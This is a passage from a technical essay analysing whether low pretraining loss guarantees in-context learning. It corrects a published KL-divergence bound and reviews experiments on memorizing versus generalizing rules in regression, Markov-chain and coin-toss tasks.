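KL(p‖q) ≤ ln( 2/(1 − δ) ) · ( c₂ᵐ + c₂ᵐ⁺¹ + c₂ᵐ⁺² + … ) = ln( 2/(1 − δ) ) · c₂ᵐ / (1 − c₂).

With c₂ = 0.5, the whole series is twice its first term. A model that answers wrongly after eight or more examples diverges from p by at most about 0.0054 nats, however long the documents are. This single model fails the definition but is within the same ε of 0.01.

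### The true concept and the delimiters

The proof should treat the bound c₂ⁿ more carefully. The constant c₂ is an upper limit on the chance of a delimiter under every concept except θ*. Under θ*, the assumption sets only a lower limit, because Xie and colleagues need delimiters to be reasonably likely there. Reizinger and colleagues drop θ* from the average over concepts, arguing that a single point has measure zero. The chance of drawing exactly θ* from a continuous range of concepts is indeed zero.

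With a finite number of concepts, the step fails. The prior might give θ* a fifth of all documents, as in Xie and colleagues' experiments, and a fifth of the average can't be dropped. But the proposition needs the finite case, because it starts from the result in Theorem 1 that p finds the right answer. The proof of that theorem divides by p(θ*), so the true concept must have positive probability. The proposition therefore combines a theorem for one kind of prior with a bound for another.

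The finite case requires an upper limit, below 1, on the total chance of a delimiter under θ*. The original theorem provides one by assuming that every transition between hidden states under θ* has a probability above some constant c₅. A state that is not a delimiter therefore always has a probability above c₅, so the total chance of a delimiter is below 1 − c₅. Reizinger and colleagues omit this assumption from their summary, but they rely on a theorem that includes it. The true concept then adds at most p(θ*) · (1 − c₅)ⁿ to the probability of a prompt-shaped text, which still vanishes exponentially, though possibly more slowly. If θ* accounts for a fifth of documents and its chance of a delimiter can be as high as 0.9, while for the other concepts it is at most 0.5, then an ε of 0.01 requires 25 examples instead of seven.

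Having several delimiter states creates a further difficulty. The constant c₂ limits the chance of reaching each particular delimiter state, but a prompt-shaped text only needs to be in any one of them at the right moment, so the bound depends on their total chance, s. Two delimiter states with a chance of 0.4 each satisfy c₂ = 0.5, but s is 0.8. The bound after eight examples is then 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, instead of 0.004, and reaching an ε of 0.01 takes 19 examples.

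With three delimiter states, the bound can fail. Suppose a concept produces tables in which every row has exactly k tokens and is followed by one of three delimiter states, each with probability 1/3. No single delimiter state has probability above c₂ = 0.5, but a delimiter always follows a complete row, so nearly all documents with this concept are prompt-shaped, however many rows they have. If tables make up a tenth of the training text, a model that changes its answer in every prompt-shaped context gets answers wrong throughout that tenth, and its extra loss does not go to zero as n grows.

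The argument works again if we assume that s is below 1 from every hidden state and under every concept, including θ*. The probability of a prompt-shaped text is then at most sⁿ, and s replaces c₂ in all the formulas above. Without that assumption, the proposition can still be proved as worded when the number of concepts is finite, because it concerns only one prompt. A model could change its answer only after that exact sequence of tokens. The probability of the sequence approaches zero under θ* as n grows, and by Theorem 1 it becomes even smaller under the rival concepts. But a model that fails on a single prompt is a much weaker counterexample than one that fails on all of them.

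The table concept also shows why the exponential rate may not carry over to real text. Spreadsheets, glossaries and lists of questions with answers have delimiters at regular places by design. The Stanford AI Lab's post uses a FAQ that alternates between questions and answers as an example of the shared formatting that could teach a model to infer a document's concept. Such formats are uncommon in the training data as a whole, but once a document contains ten rows, an eleventh is likely. We would have to measure how rare real prompts are, since we can't derive this from the mathematics of hidden Markov models.

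### Confident wrong answers

A small change to the construction makes it clear that the altered model has failed to learn the task. Without this change, one might doubt the failure, because the model gives its wrong answer only slightly more probability than the correct one.

Let r be any rule for answering prompts. It might always name the runner-up with certainty, or it might ignore the examples and look only at the test input. In prompt-shaped contexts, let the model use the mixture

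q(y | context) = (1 − η) · r(y | context) + η · p(y | context),

where η is a small number such as 0.01. In all other contexts it matches p. The mixture never gives a token less than η times its probability under p, so the logarithm of p/q never exceeds ln(1/η). The cost per prompt is therefore at most ln(1/η) nats, whatever r is. For η = 0.01 that is 4.6 nats, less than seven times the cost of a bare change of answer.

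The rarity of prompts makes up for this after two or three more examples. The table shows how many examples it takes to bring the bound on the total divergence below 0.01 nats when the total chance of a delimiter is at most 0.5.

| Behaviour on prompt-shaped contexts | Highest cost per prompt (nats) | Examples needed, wrong at one length only | Examples needed, wrong at that length and all longer ones |
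|---|---|---|---|
| Barely prefers a wrong answer | 0.69 | 7 | 8 |
| At least 90% on a wrong answer | 2.30 | 8 | 9 |
| At least 99% on a wrong answer | 4.61 | 9 | 10 |
| At least 99.9% on a wrong answer | 6.91 | 10 | 11 |

In this setting, a model within 0.01 nats of p can assign 99% probability to a wrong answer on every prompt with ten or more examples. The near-tie in the published proof shortens the algebra, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Because r is arbitrary, the same argument covers a model that follows the examples only when they agree with its prior. We expect a real model to fail more like this than by swapping two answers.

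### From a distribution to a trained network

With these repairs, the result shows that some distributions are extremely close to p but do not learn from examples. It does not show how common they are among the distributions that a network might learn, because the proof allows q to be any distribution. If a model could only be a mixture of the same concepts with different prior weights, Theorem 1 would apply as long as θ* had positive weight, and the model would find the right answer given enough examples. The model's form would then rule out behaviour like that of the altered model, whatever its loss.

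Later theorems on in-context learning avoid the counterexample by assuming more than a small KL divergence. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, allow for imperfect pretraining and prove that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the accuracy required. But they assume that, with enough training data, the model's next-token probabilities come within a chosen tolerance of the true ones after every context, however rare. The altered model violates this assumption. If the two most likely answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, it moves each of them by more than 0.42, and the error stays that large even as the KL divergence goes to zero. Wies and colleagues also assume that every concept has at least some fixed minimum prior probability. *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (2025)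 instead requires the training data as a whole to be close to the distribution of prompts, so prompts cannot be as rare as the counterexample requires.

The proof leaves open whether a transformer could represent the altered model. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) studies what transformers can express in a similar setting, where several short sequences from a hidden Markov model, separated by delimiters, come before the one to be continued. That work concerns the useful predictor, while the altered one would also have to check that delimiters stand at regular positions and then change the answer. This seems a small addition for a network that already tracks positions, but Reizinger and colleagues do not construct such a network. Even if a transformer could represent the altered model, that would be no reason to expect training to reach it.

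Trained networks come close to the best possible predictor on data from hidden Markov models, at least on average. Riechers and colleagues tested transformers on artificial sources including the "Even process", in which the number of 1s between any two 0s is always even. A predictor may have to look back any distance to know whether the current run of 1s can end, yet the transformers' loss converged to the predicted curve. However, such a curve could not reveal the altered model, because its loss at the position of the answer after n examples would be only about 0.69 · sⁿ nats higher. If s is 0.5, the difference after ten examples is less than 0.001 nats.

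The only way to find out is to test trained models on the prompts, as Xie and colleagues did. They trained transformers and LSTMs on GINC, a dataset they built from a mixture of five equally likely concepts, with about ten million tokens in 1,000 documents. The correct answer to each test prompt was the most likely one under θ*, so a perfect score was possible in principle. A model that swapped the two most likely answers would score close to zero on long prompts. The table gives the results for prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each, averaged over five training runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

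| Vocabulary | Model | Validation loss | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% (± 7.1) |
| 50 | Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% (± 3.4) |
| 50 | LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% (± 1.1) |
| 100 | Transformer, 12 layers | 1.42 | 84.6% (± 3.0) |
| 100 | LSTM | 1.44 | 95.8% (± 1.5) |
| 150 | Transformer, 12 layers | 1.28 | 98.4% (± 0.4) |
| 150 | LSTM | 1.31 | 99.2% (± 1.1) |

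Unlike the altered model, all of these models learned from the examples to a large degree, so training on this data did not produce the failure that the proposition allows. Loss was still a poor guide to how well they learned. With each vocabulary, the LSTM had a slightly higher loss than the transformer but also a higher accuracy, by over ten percentage points for vocabularies of 50 and 100. The difference in accuracy between the two transformers with a loss of 1.33 is within the margin of error.

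The training data mattered too. When Xie and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on documents from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt did not improve its accuracy. In-context learning also failed after training on random transitions, even though that data contained every possible pair of successive tokens. The proposition does not address these differences, because it compares distributions and leaves out how a network learns one of them.

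## Two prediction rules that fit the same training tasks

In Xie and colleagues' setting, a perfect model of the training data learns from the examples in a prompt, but Reizinger and colleagues showed that a nearly perfect one may not. In other settings, the perfect model fails. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on prompts whose examples are noisy values of a linear function. The rule with the lowest possible loss on their training data predicts badly for functions outside the training set, while a standard statistical method with a higher loss predicts well for them.

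### Regression inside a prompt

A task in this experiment is a vector w of D numbers. An example is a pair (x, y), where x is a random vector of D numbers and y is w·x plus noise of variance σ². A prompt lists several examples of one task and ends with a new x, and the model must predict its y. Before training, the researchers draw M task vectors from a standard normal distribution and keep this pool fixed. Each training sequence uses a task from this pool with new inputs and noise.

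The model outputs a number instead of token probabilities, so its loss is the squared error averaged over all the outputs in a sequence. If we treat each prediction as the mean of a normal distribution with variance σ², an extra squared error of e adds e/(2σ²) nats of log loss.

The best predictor for this training data weights each task in the pool by how well it explains the examples, and then uses the weighted average as its estimate of w:

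ŵ = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_M w_M, with aᵢ proportional to exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / (2σ²) ).

The weights add up to 1, and j runs over the examples in the prompt. This is the memorizing predictor, so called because it treats every prompt as one of the tasks seen in training. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs in the prompt, y lists their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with a slight pull towards zero. It makes no use of the pool, and no other rule does better on tasks drawn afresh from the normal distribution.

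Both rules are Bayes predictors, and they differ only in the tasks their priors include. On a task from the pool, both become more accurate as the prompt grows. A measure that only checks whether more context helps on training data would therefore classify both as in-context learning.

### A pool of two slopes

Let D be 1, so that a task is just a slope, and let the pool contain only the slopes +1 and −1. The noise variance is 0.25 and every input is x = 1. If S is the sum of the outputs in a prompt with n examples, the two formulas reduce to

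memorizing: ŵ = tanh(4S), ridge: ŵ = S / (n + 0.25).

When a prompt has 100 examples of slope +1, S is about 100, give or take 5, and the memorizing rule predicts 1 almost exactly. Ridge also predicts close to 1, but the noise in the 100 examples does not quite average out. Ridge's expected squared error is 0.25/100.25, or about 0.0025, which is 1% of the noise variance and adds 0.005 nats to the loss.

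Suppose a new task has slope 0.5 and 100 examples, without noise to keep the arithmetic simple. Then S is 50. Ridge predicts 50/100.25, about 0.50, while the memorizing rule still predicts 1.0. The memorizing rule's squared error is 0.25, a hundred times ridge's loss on a training task. With more examples, the memorizing rule puts even more weight on the wrong slope.

| Examples in the prompt | Memorizing: squared error, slope +1 | Ridge: squared error, slope +1 | Memorizing: prediction, slope 0.5 | Ridge: prediction, slope 0.5 |
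|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.200 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 10 | under 0.000001 | 0.024 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 100 | under 0.000001 | 0.0025 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The training loss includes every prediction in a sequence, and ridge's disadvantage is largest after the first few examples. Averaged over all predictions from the start of the prompt to the hundredth example, the gap is about 0.011, or 4.5% of the noise variance.

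This case supports two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The first is that rules with similar training loss can disagree about a new task, which is the concern of non-identifiability. The second is that the rule with the lowest loss gets the new task wrong. Training rewards good predictions for slopes of +1 and −1, while the user wants good predictions for a slope of 0.5, and this mismatch would remain even if the loss singled out one rule.

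Unlike impossible prompts such as bbaab, the prompt with slope 0.5 has a correct continuation under the training distribution. With noise, a slope of +1 can produce 100 outputs that average 0.5, although this is ten standard deviations below the expected average. A slope of −1 is far less likely to produce that average. So if +1 and −1 are the only possible slopes, the correct prediction is 1.0, and a model that gives it has learned the training distribution perfectly.

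We can isolate non-identifiability with a hybrid rule. After 100 examples, the hybrid follows the memorizing rule if the average output is within 0.25 of +1 or −1, and ridge otherwise. On a training task, the average falls outside those ranges about six times in ten million, so the hybrid's extra squared error is only about 0.00000004. Yet it predicts 0.50 for the new slope. No realistic measurement of training loss could distinguish the hybrid from the memorizing rule, but only the hybrid handles the new task. A careful experimenter could, however, distinguish ridge's loss from the optimum.

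### How many tasks it takes

Raventós and colleagues used vectors of eight numbers, up to 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25. Their main model was a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture, eight layers and a width of 128. They trained it on pools of different sizes, for 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, and compared its predictions with those of both rules.

With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformer closely matched the memorizing rule. It was close to optimal on tasks from the pool and much worse than ridge on new ones. With larger pools, its predictions shifted from the memorizing rule towards ridge. Its error on new tasks fell well below the memorizing rule's, but it no longer reached the lowest possible training loss.

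The memorizing rule minimizes the loss, so the researchers tested whether more training on the same pool would bring the model closer to it. They raised the number of sequences per step to 512 and then 1,024. For pools of 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra data made the model less like ridge. The effect reversed somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and above that threshold more data brought the model closer to ridge. Doubling the number of steps instead gave the same threshold. In the original runs with 2¹⁵ tasks, each task appeared about 3,900 times in training, so the model had plenty of opportunity to learn the pool.

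A smaller network, with four layers and a width of 64, had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Training it four times as long, for two million steps, did not change the threshold. This is evidence against the explanation that models above the threshold had not trained for long enough, though Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that their runs were finite and that the learning rate shrank towards the end.

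Another possibility is that the transformer memorized the pool but could not store so many tasks precisely. To test this, the researchers blurred the memorizing rule by replacing each task in the pool with a small cloud of similar tasks. They chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better.

The threshold also depends on the problem and the network. It was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for vectors of 8 numbers, 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. This growth is modest compared with the number of tasks needed to cover the space, which grows exponentially with its dimension. Making the small network deeper or wider raised the threshold. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, lowered it but also made predictions worse.

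### How unequal the losses are

Whether this experiment illustrates non-identifiability depends on how close the two rules are in training loss, and a short calculation suggests that they are not close at the threshold. Suppose that each rule gives a full probability distribution for the next output. A predictor that starts from the normal distribution has to learn the task from the examples, and over a whole sequence this costs it as many nats as the examples carry information about the task. For 16 examples that is, on average,

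½ · E[ ln det(I + XᵀX/σ²) ] ≈ 15.4 nats.

A predictor that uses the pool only has to identify which of the M tasks produced the sequence, which adds at most ln M nats to its loss, or 10.4 nats for 2¹⁵ tasks. Without the pool, the loss is therefore at least 5.0 nats higher per sequence on average, or 0.31 nats per prediction. The per-prediction figure is about nine times the difference between Oskin's best and worst converged runs of GPT-2 small. The transformers minimized squared error, so the figure only indicates the scale of their actual gap in loss.

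At the threshold, the memorizing rule has a clearly lower training loss than the generalizing rule but does worse on new tasks. The transformers that perform well on new tasks are those that stop short of the lowest loss. Raventós and colleagues draw the same conclusion, noting that solutions with a lower training loss exist and that more data takes the models further from them. Turnbull and Simon (2026) write in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that learning the generalizing solution "is really just underfitting the memorizing solution".

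The gap closes as the pool grows. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, point out that the memorizing rule has the lower expected loss for every finite pool, but that its estimates converge to those of ridge as the number of tasks goes to infinity. In the calculation above, the lower limit on the gap reaches zero only at nearly five million tasks. By then the pool covers the space far more densely, so the memorizing rule also predicts better on new tasks. In this setting, adding tasks tends to shrink the differences in loss and behaviour together.

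Which tasks are in the pool also matters, not only how many. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks each, adjusted to have the same mean and spread. The pools differed mainly in kurtosis, which reflects how heavy a distribution's tails are. All the models first approached ridge. Those trained on an ordinary random pool then began to memorize. Models whose pool had a kurtosis closer to a normal distribution's began later, and those whose pool matched the normal distribution's kurtosis stayed close to ridge throughout training. The number of tasks is therefore only a rough measure of task diversity. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks, so for real text even the number is hard to define.

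### In-context learning that fades during training

A single training run can also move from one rule to the other. Singh, Chan and colleagues showed this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), using images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence had eight labeled images, followed by a ninth for the model to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the model could find them and copy their label. But each class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could also memorize the labels and ignore the context.

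Two tests separated these strategies. In the context test, the context contained images from two classes, with one class randomly relabelled 0 and the other 1. Memorized labels were useless, and guessing between the two new labels gave 50% accuracy. In the memory test, no image in the context belonged to the query image's class, so only memorized labels could help.

The standard model had 12 layers and a width of 64, and trained on 1,600 classes with 20 images each. Accuracy on the context test rose early and then fell, while accuracy on the memory test slowly increased and training loss kept improving. An earlier experiment with the same settings found no decline, but it stopped after 500,000 steps, before context accuracy peaked. Singh and colleagues continued most of their runs to 50 million steps. They used only two random starting points per setting, but saw no qualitative difference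 between them.

This case is closer to non-identifiability than the regression experiment. Because the labels never change and the context always contains the right one, an ideal version of either strategy would have zero training loss. The two would give different answers only on relabelled prompts, which never occur in training, so a model could reach the lowest possible loss and still pass the context test. The trained networks had not reached zero loss, however, and their loss kept falling as they came to rely on memory. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens, never picks out matching images with perfect sharpness, which gives memorized labels a slight advantage. Consistent with this, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in-context learning persists when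 the context contains the exact image the model has to label.

In either case, someone who picks the saved copy of a model with the lowest loss may get one that is worse at learning from its prompt than an earlier copy. Singh and colleagues warn that developers might not notice, because the decline is gradual and does not show up in the loss.

They also swapped the labels of two familiar classes within the prompt, much like the film reviews with reversed labels. A model trained on 1,600 classes never followed the swapped labels more than half the time. With 12,800 classes, accuracy on the swapped labels rose above 50% and then declined. These runs were shorter and used image representations from a pretrained network, so their timing is not comparable with that of the main runs.

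In-context learning declined at every depth the researchers tried, and an 18-layer model had a lower peak than the 12-layer one. Wider models had higher peaks and declined more slowly, as did models trained on more classes. When the researchers made some classes much more common than others, as words are in natural language, the peak came later, but with a very uneven distribution in-context learning never appeared. When they replaced the images with token representations from LLaMA, a family of language models, in-context learning emerged from only some starting points, and it faded in all of those cases.

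L2 regularization, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss, was the most effective remedy. As the researchers increased the penalty, in-context learning declined more slowly, and then did not decline at all during their runs. With coefficients above 0.0001, the decline returned, and the model did not memorize the labels either. Even the settings that preserved in-context learning produced little or no memorization, so regularization did not produce a model that could do both. The penalty also changes the objective, and the total loss, including the penalty, levelled off at a higher value instead of continuing to fall.

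Regression shows the same rise and fall. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) repeated Raventós and colleagues' task and found that, with pools of 2⁷ to 2¹¹ tasks, transformers first matched ridge on new tasks and then drifted towards the memorizing rule. Using half the noise variance, Carroll and colleagues followed this drift in a wide two-layer transformer over 150,000 training steps and recorded when the error on new tasks was lowest.

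| Tasks in the pool | Step with the lowest error on new tasks | Rule that the final model resembled |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge |

With more training tasks in the pool, the model kept improving on new tasks for longer. The switch to ridge came at a far smaller pool than in Raventós and colleagues' experiment, so the threshold is not a fixed property of the task. Each row of the table comes from a single run, and all the runs started from the same weights, so we can't tell how much the timing varies by chance.

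*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern mathematically. In its model, training loss falls steadily regardless of the number of training tasks, but loss on new tasks rises during training if there are few tasks and falls if there are many. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports transience in a range of artificial settings, including one where the model never forms induction heads, so the effect does not depend on them.

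### Four rules for Markov chains

In these experiments the model predicts a number or a label for each new item. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to language modelling, in which a transformer predicts the next token of a sequence. Each sequence comes from a Markov chain, which is like a hidden Markov model except that the states are the tokens. Before training, the researchers fixed a pool of between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten states. They trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences of 512 states, then tested it on chains from the pool and on new ones.

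Park and colleagues found that four rules, or mixtures of them, described the transformer's predictions. Each rule counts either single states ("unigrams") or pairs of successive states ("bigrams"). It then uses these counts either to identify a training chain, which they call retrieval, or to estimate the probabilities directly, which they call inference.

| Rule | What it does with the context | Best suited to |
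|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | Weights the training chains by how well their overall state frequencies fit | Training chains |
| Bigram retrieval | Weights the training chains by how well their transitions fit | Training chains |
| Unigram inference | Predicts each state at its frequency in the context | Neither; ignores the current state |
| Bigram inference | Predicts each state by how often it has followed the current one | New chains |

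Bigram retrieval corresponds to the memorizing rule in regression, and bigram inference to ridge. If the current state is i, bigram inference gives state j the probability

(1 + number of times j followed i) / (10 + number of times i occurred).

For example, if i has occurred 40 times and j followed it 20 times, the probability that j comes next is 21/50, or 0.42. The extra 1 and 10 prevent any state from having zero probability just because it has not yet followed i.

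Park and colleagues mapped which rule dominated as they varied the number of chains, the training time and the length of the context. With few chains, retrieval dominated, and the model did well on training chains but badly on new ones. Among models trained for 839 steps, the error on new chains dropped abruptly once there were around 64 training chains, and with larger pools there was almost no gap between new and familiar chains. With 128 chains, both errors fell together at about 600 steps, when an induction head formed. After that, the error on new chains rose again while the error on training chains continued to fall. Changing the context length alone could also change which rule dominated. A context can be long enough to recognize a familiar chain but too short to estimate all the transitions of a new one. On new chains, retrieval gets worse as the context grows, for the same reason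 that 100 examples did not help the memorizing rule with a slope of 0.5.

Here too, the lowest-loss rule fails on new chains, so the slow return to retrieval reflects a mismatch between the training objective and the goal. But the same runs provide some evidence of non-identifiability. In one run with 128 chains and a different way of encoding positions, the appearance of bigram inference changed the error on training chains only slightly but the error on new chains drastically, and the training curve stayed smooth throughout. Copies of that model saved on either side of the change would have had similar losses but very different abilities.

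The effect of model size is less clear. When Park and colleagues made their network four times as wide, bigram inference appeared only with at least 1,024 chains, 16 times as many as at the original width. They suggest that a larger network memorizes the chains sooner. Raventós and colleagues' small network also needed more tasks when they widened it. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, however, wider networks retained in-context learning for longer. Any one of these experiments is therefore a poor basis for predicting what a larger model will do.

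The architecture and the pool of tasks together do not determine which rule a network learns, because the random seed can also affect it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied the same kind of task and found that bigram inference needed about 94 chains to emerge. They then trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the seed. Some developed bigram inference early, and others had not done so after 50,000 steps, with few cases in between. The study did not match these networks by loss, so it does not show that models with equal loss learn different rules.

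With somewhat more than 94 chains, bigram inference emerged but later gave way to retrieval. Gibson and colleagues timed this by when the training loss dropped below the lowest level that bigram inference can reach, which a network can do only if it has memorized something about the pool. The training time needed to reach that point grew rapidly with the number of chains. From this trend they infer a second threshold, beyond which bigram inference would last indefinitely, but they could not observe it directly because the loss was still slowly falling when training ended.

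A model's individual predictions can reveal a change of rule that its average loss hides. Park and colleagues found the mixture of the four rules that best matched a model's predictions on sequences from training chains. The weights in that mixture let them predict how well the model would do on new chains, including the rise and later decline in its performance, without testing it on any. This method requires writing down all the candidate rules in advance, which is feasible for a ten-state Markov chain but not yet for a model that processes film reviews.

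## Prompts that match none of the training tasks

A prompt is misspecified if its examples come from a process that no training task describes. The noisy examples of slope 0.5, given to a model trained only on slopes of +1 and −1, were one case. Ferenc Huszár, a co-author of Reizinger's, poses a simpler version of the problem in a research note titled *A Research Question*. He asks what a model will predict if it trains on sequences of tosses from a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3, and then has to continue a sequence from a fair coin.

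### A fair coin after two biased ones

Assume that the two training coins are equally common. Each head is twice as likely under the 2/3 coin as under the 1/3 coin, and each tail is half as likely. If a prompt has S more heads than tails, the odds on the 2/3 coin are therefore 2^S to 1. Its posterior weight is w = 2^S / (1 + 2^S), and the Bayes prediction for heads is

w · 2/3 + (1 − w) · 1/3 = (1 + w)/3.

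When heads and tails balance, w is 1/2 and so is the prediction, which is correct. But a lead of two heads already moves it to 0.60, and a lead of six to 0.66. In n tosses of a fair coin the lead is typically around √n, so long prompts rarely stay balanced. After 200 tosses, heads or tails leads by at least six in 72% of sequences, and the prediction is then within about 0.005 of 2/3 or 1/3. Either of those costs

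½ ln( (1/2) / (2/3) ) + ½ ln( (1/2) / (1/3) ) = 0.059 nats

per toss more than predicting 1/2. Averaged over all fair-coin sequences, the extra loss after 200 tosses is 0.049 nats, and it creeps up towards 0.059 as the prompt grows.

Huszár points out that a Bayesian posterior normally contracts to the training task closest to the true source. Here the true source is a fair coin and the two training coins are equally close to it, so the posterior never settles permanently on either. The difference between the numbers of heads and tails keeps returning to zero, and the prediction keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3.

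Keeping w at 1/2 would give the right answer every time. A fixed blend of the training tasks can thus describe a new source better than any one of them. Bayes' rule does not find this blend because it assumes that a single coin produced the whole sequence. Estimating the bias from the tosses as (heads + 1)/(n + 2) would also do well, with an extra loss of about 0.0025 nats after 200 tosses.

Training says very little about which of these rules a model should follow on long balanced prompts. The probability that a training sequence of 200 tosses has exactly 100 heads is

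C(200, 100) · (2/9)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000004,

where C(200, 100) is the number of ways to arrange the heads. A fair coin gives exactly 100 heads only 5.6% of the time, so a wider range is a fairer test. Between 93 and 107 heads turn up in 71% of fair-coin sequences, but in only about one training sequence in 13,000. The note names three things a model might do on such prompts: match Bayesian inference, beat it, or produce garbage. The table prices an example of each at the 201st toss, after a prompt with 93 to 107 heads.

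| Behaviour | Predicted chance of heads | Extra loss on the fair coin (nats) | Most it can add to training loss at that toss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Between 1/3 and 2/3, depending on the lead | 0 to 0.059 | 0 |
| Better than Bayesian | 1/2 | 0 | 0.000004 |
| Poor | 1/100 | 1.61 | 0.0002 |

A low training loss constrains a model's answers to short prompts more than to long ones. About 14% of training sequences are exactly balanced after ten tosses, so a model that mishandled those would have a noticeably higher loss. As with the slope of 0.5, the Bayesian answer is correct under the training distribution even for long balanced prompts, up to the length of the training sequences. The training distribution does not define a correct answer for prompts longer than that.

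### What a transformer trained on two coins does

Feder and Urbanke (2026) came close to running this experiment in *Learning Source Structure*. They trained a small two-layer transformer on 1.28 million sequences from coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. On new sequences from the same coins, its predictions diverged from the exact Bayes predictions by about 0.00001 bits per toss (a bit is 0.69 nats). They then gave it 4,096 sequences from a coin with a bias of 0.4.

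An exact Bayes predictor settles on the 0.2 coin, which gives it an excess loss of 0.151 bits per toss in the long run. The transformer also had a lasting excess loss, but it was smaller than that of exact Bayes for part of the prompt. The difference was largest after 97 tosses, when the transformer's loss was 0.039 bits lower. The excess loss of exact Bayes at that point is about 0.155 bits by the researchers' formula, so the transformer avoided a quarter of it. This departure from Bayes is about 4,000 times as large as the average departure on training coins.

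The rarity of such prompts in training can explain why the model's behavior on them was free to vary, but not the direction in which it varied. A coin with a bias of 0.2 gives 39 or more heads in 97 tosses about four times in a million. Roughly 640,000 of the training sequences came from that coin, so perhaps two or three of them looked like a typical prompt from the 0.4 coin.

The transformer also had lower loss than exact Bayes when the coin changed partway through. After 128 tosses at a bias of 0.2 and then 100 at 0.8, exact Bayes still gives more weight to the wrong coin and loses about 1.1 bits per toss. The transformer's loss was 0.174 bits lower, so it also adapted late, but not as late as Bayes. A second transformer, trained on biases spread evenly from 0 to 1, stayed within 0.009 bits of its own Bayes predictor in all three tests. A bias of 0.4 is an ordinary training task for that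 model, and the Bayes penalty shrinks to zero.

This result comes closest to answering Huszár's question directly. The models' predictions were mostly Bayesian, and slightly better where they differed. But Feder and Urbanke trained only one model on each set of coins, so another random seed might have deviated in the other direction. They also tested no coin midway between the two, where the posterior does not settle.

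The researchers compared several networks on a harder source. Each of its 64 tokens stands for a pair of symbols, and in training the two symbols follow independent Markov chains. For the test, they shuffled the token labels, so the two symbols in each pair a model had learned no longer followed independent chains. A Bayes predictor that still assumes independence has a higher loss on every token, however long the prompt. For one type of chain, the predicted increase was 2.24 bits per token, which would leave the loss only about 0.65 bits below that of guessing evenly among the 64 labels.

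After 1,024 tokens, exact Bayesian inference had a penalty of 2.299 bits. A two-layer transformer had 2.309, and two four-layer transformers, trained with different seeds and separately drawn data, had 2.300 and 2.305. The four-layer networks also agreed after 32 tokens, when each was 0.062 bits worse than exact Bayes. The networks made nearly the same large error, which Bayesian inference predicts, so these results don't support the idea that near-optimal models diverge from one another once the prompt leaves the training family.

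Average loss may still be too coarse to show differences. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) studied transformers trained on coin tosses and on balls drawn from urns with 12 possible outcomes. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also used the urn task. As the number of training urns grew, the distribution over urns implied by a model's outputs shifted from memorizing to generalizing, but comparing its predictions did not show this shift.

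### Tasks in directions that training left out

With linear functions, researchers can control how far a new task lies from the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues used the regression prompts described earlier in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), but drew each task vector from a cap of a ten-dimensional unit sphere. A cap with a half-angle of 15° contains only vectors within 15° of a fixed direction, and a cap with a half-angle of 180° is the whole sphere. They trained a separate ten-layer transformer on each of 12 caps, with 50 examples per prompt, and tested each transformer on tasks at every angle.

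Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well in all directions, including almost directly opposite the cap's centre. The Bayes-optimal predictor for a 120° cap cannot do this, because it assigns probability only to vectors inside the cap. These are all at least 55° from the opposite tasks, so its squared error there is at least 0.85. Even models trained on caps of 45° to 105° did better on the opposite tasks than the Bayes-optimal predictor for their own cap.

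Without noise, ten examples determine the task vector exactly, so a prompt from outside the cap is impossible under the training distribution, like bbaab in the artificial language. When the researchers added noise with variance 0.25, such prompts became improbable rather than impossible, and the switch moved to about 135°.

The two candidate rules have nearly the same training loss at these angles. In ten dimensions, a 135° cap covers 99.3% of the sphere. A predictor that treats every direction as possible therefore has a loss at most −ln of that fraction higher than one restricted to the cap. This is about 0.0075 nats over a whole prompt, or 0.00015 nats per example. In the experiment by Raventós and colleagues, the corresponding gap at the threshold was at least 5 nats per sequence.

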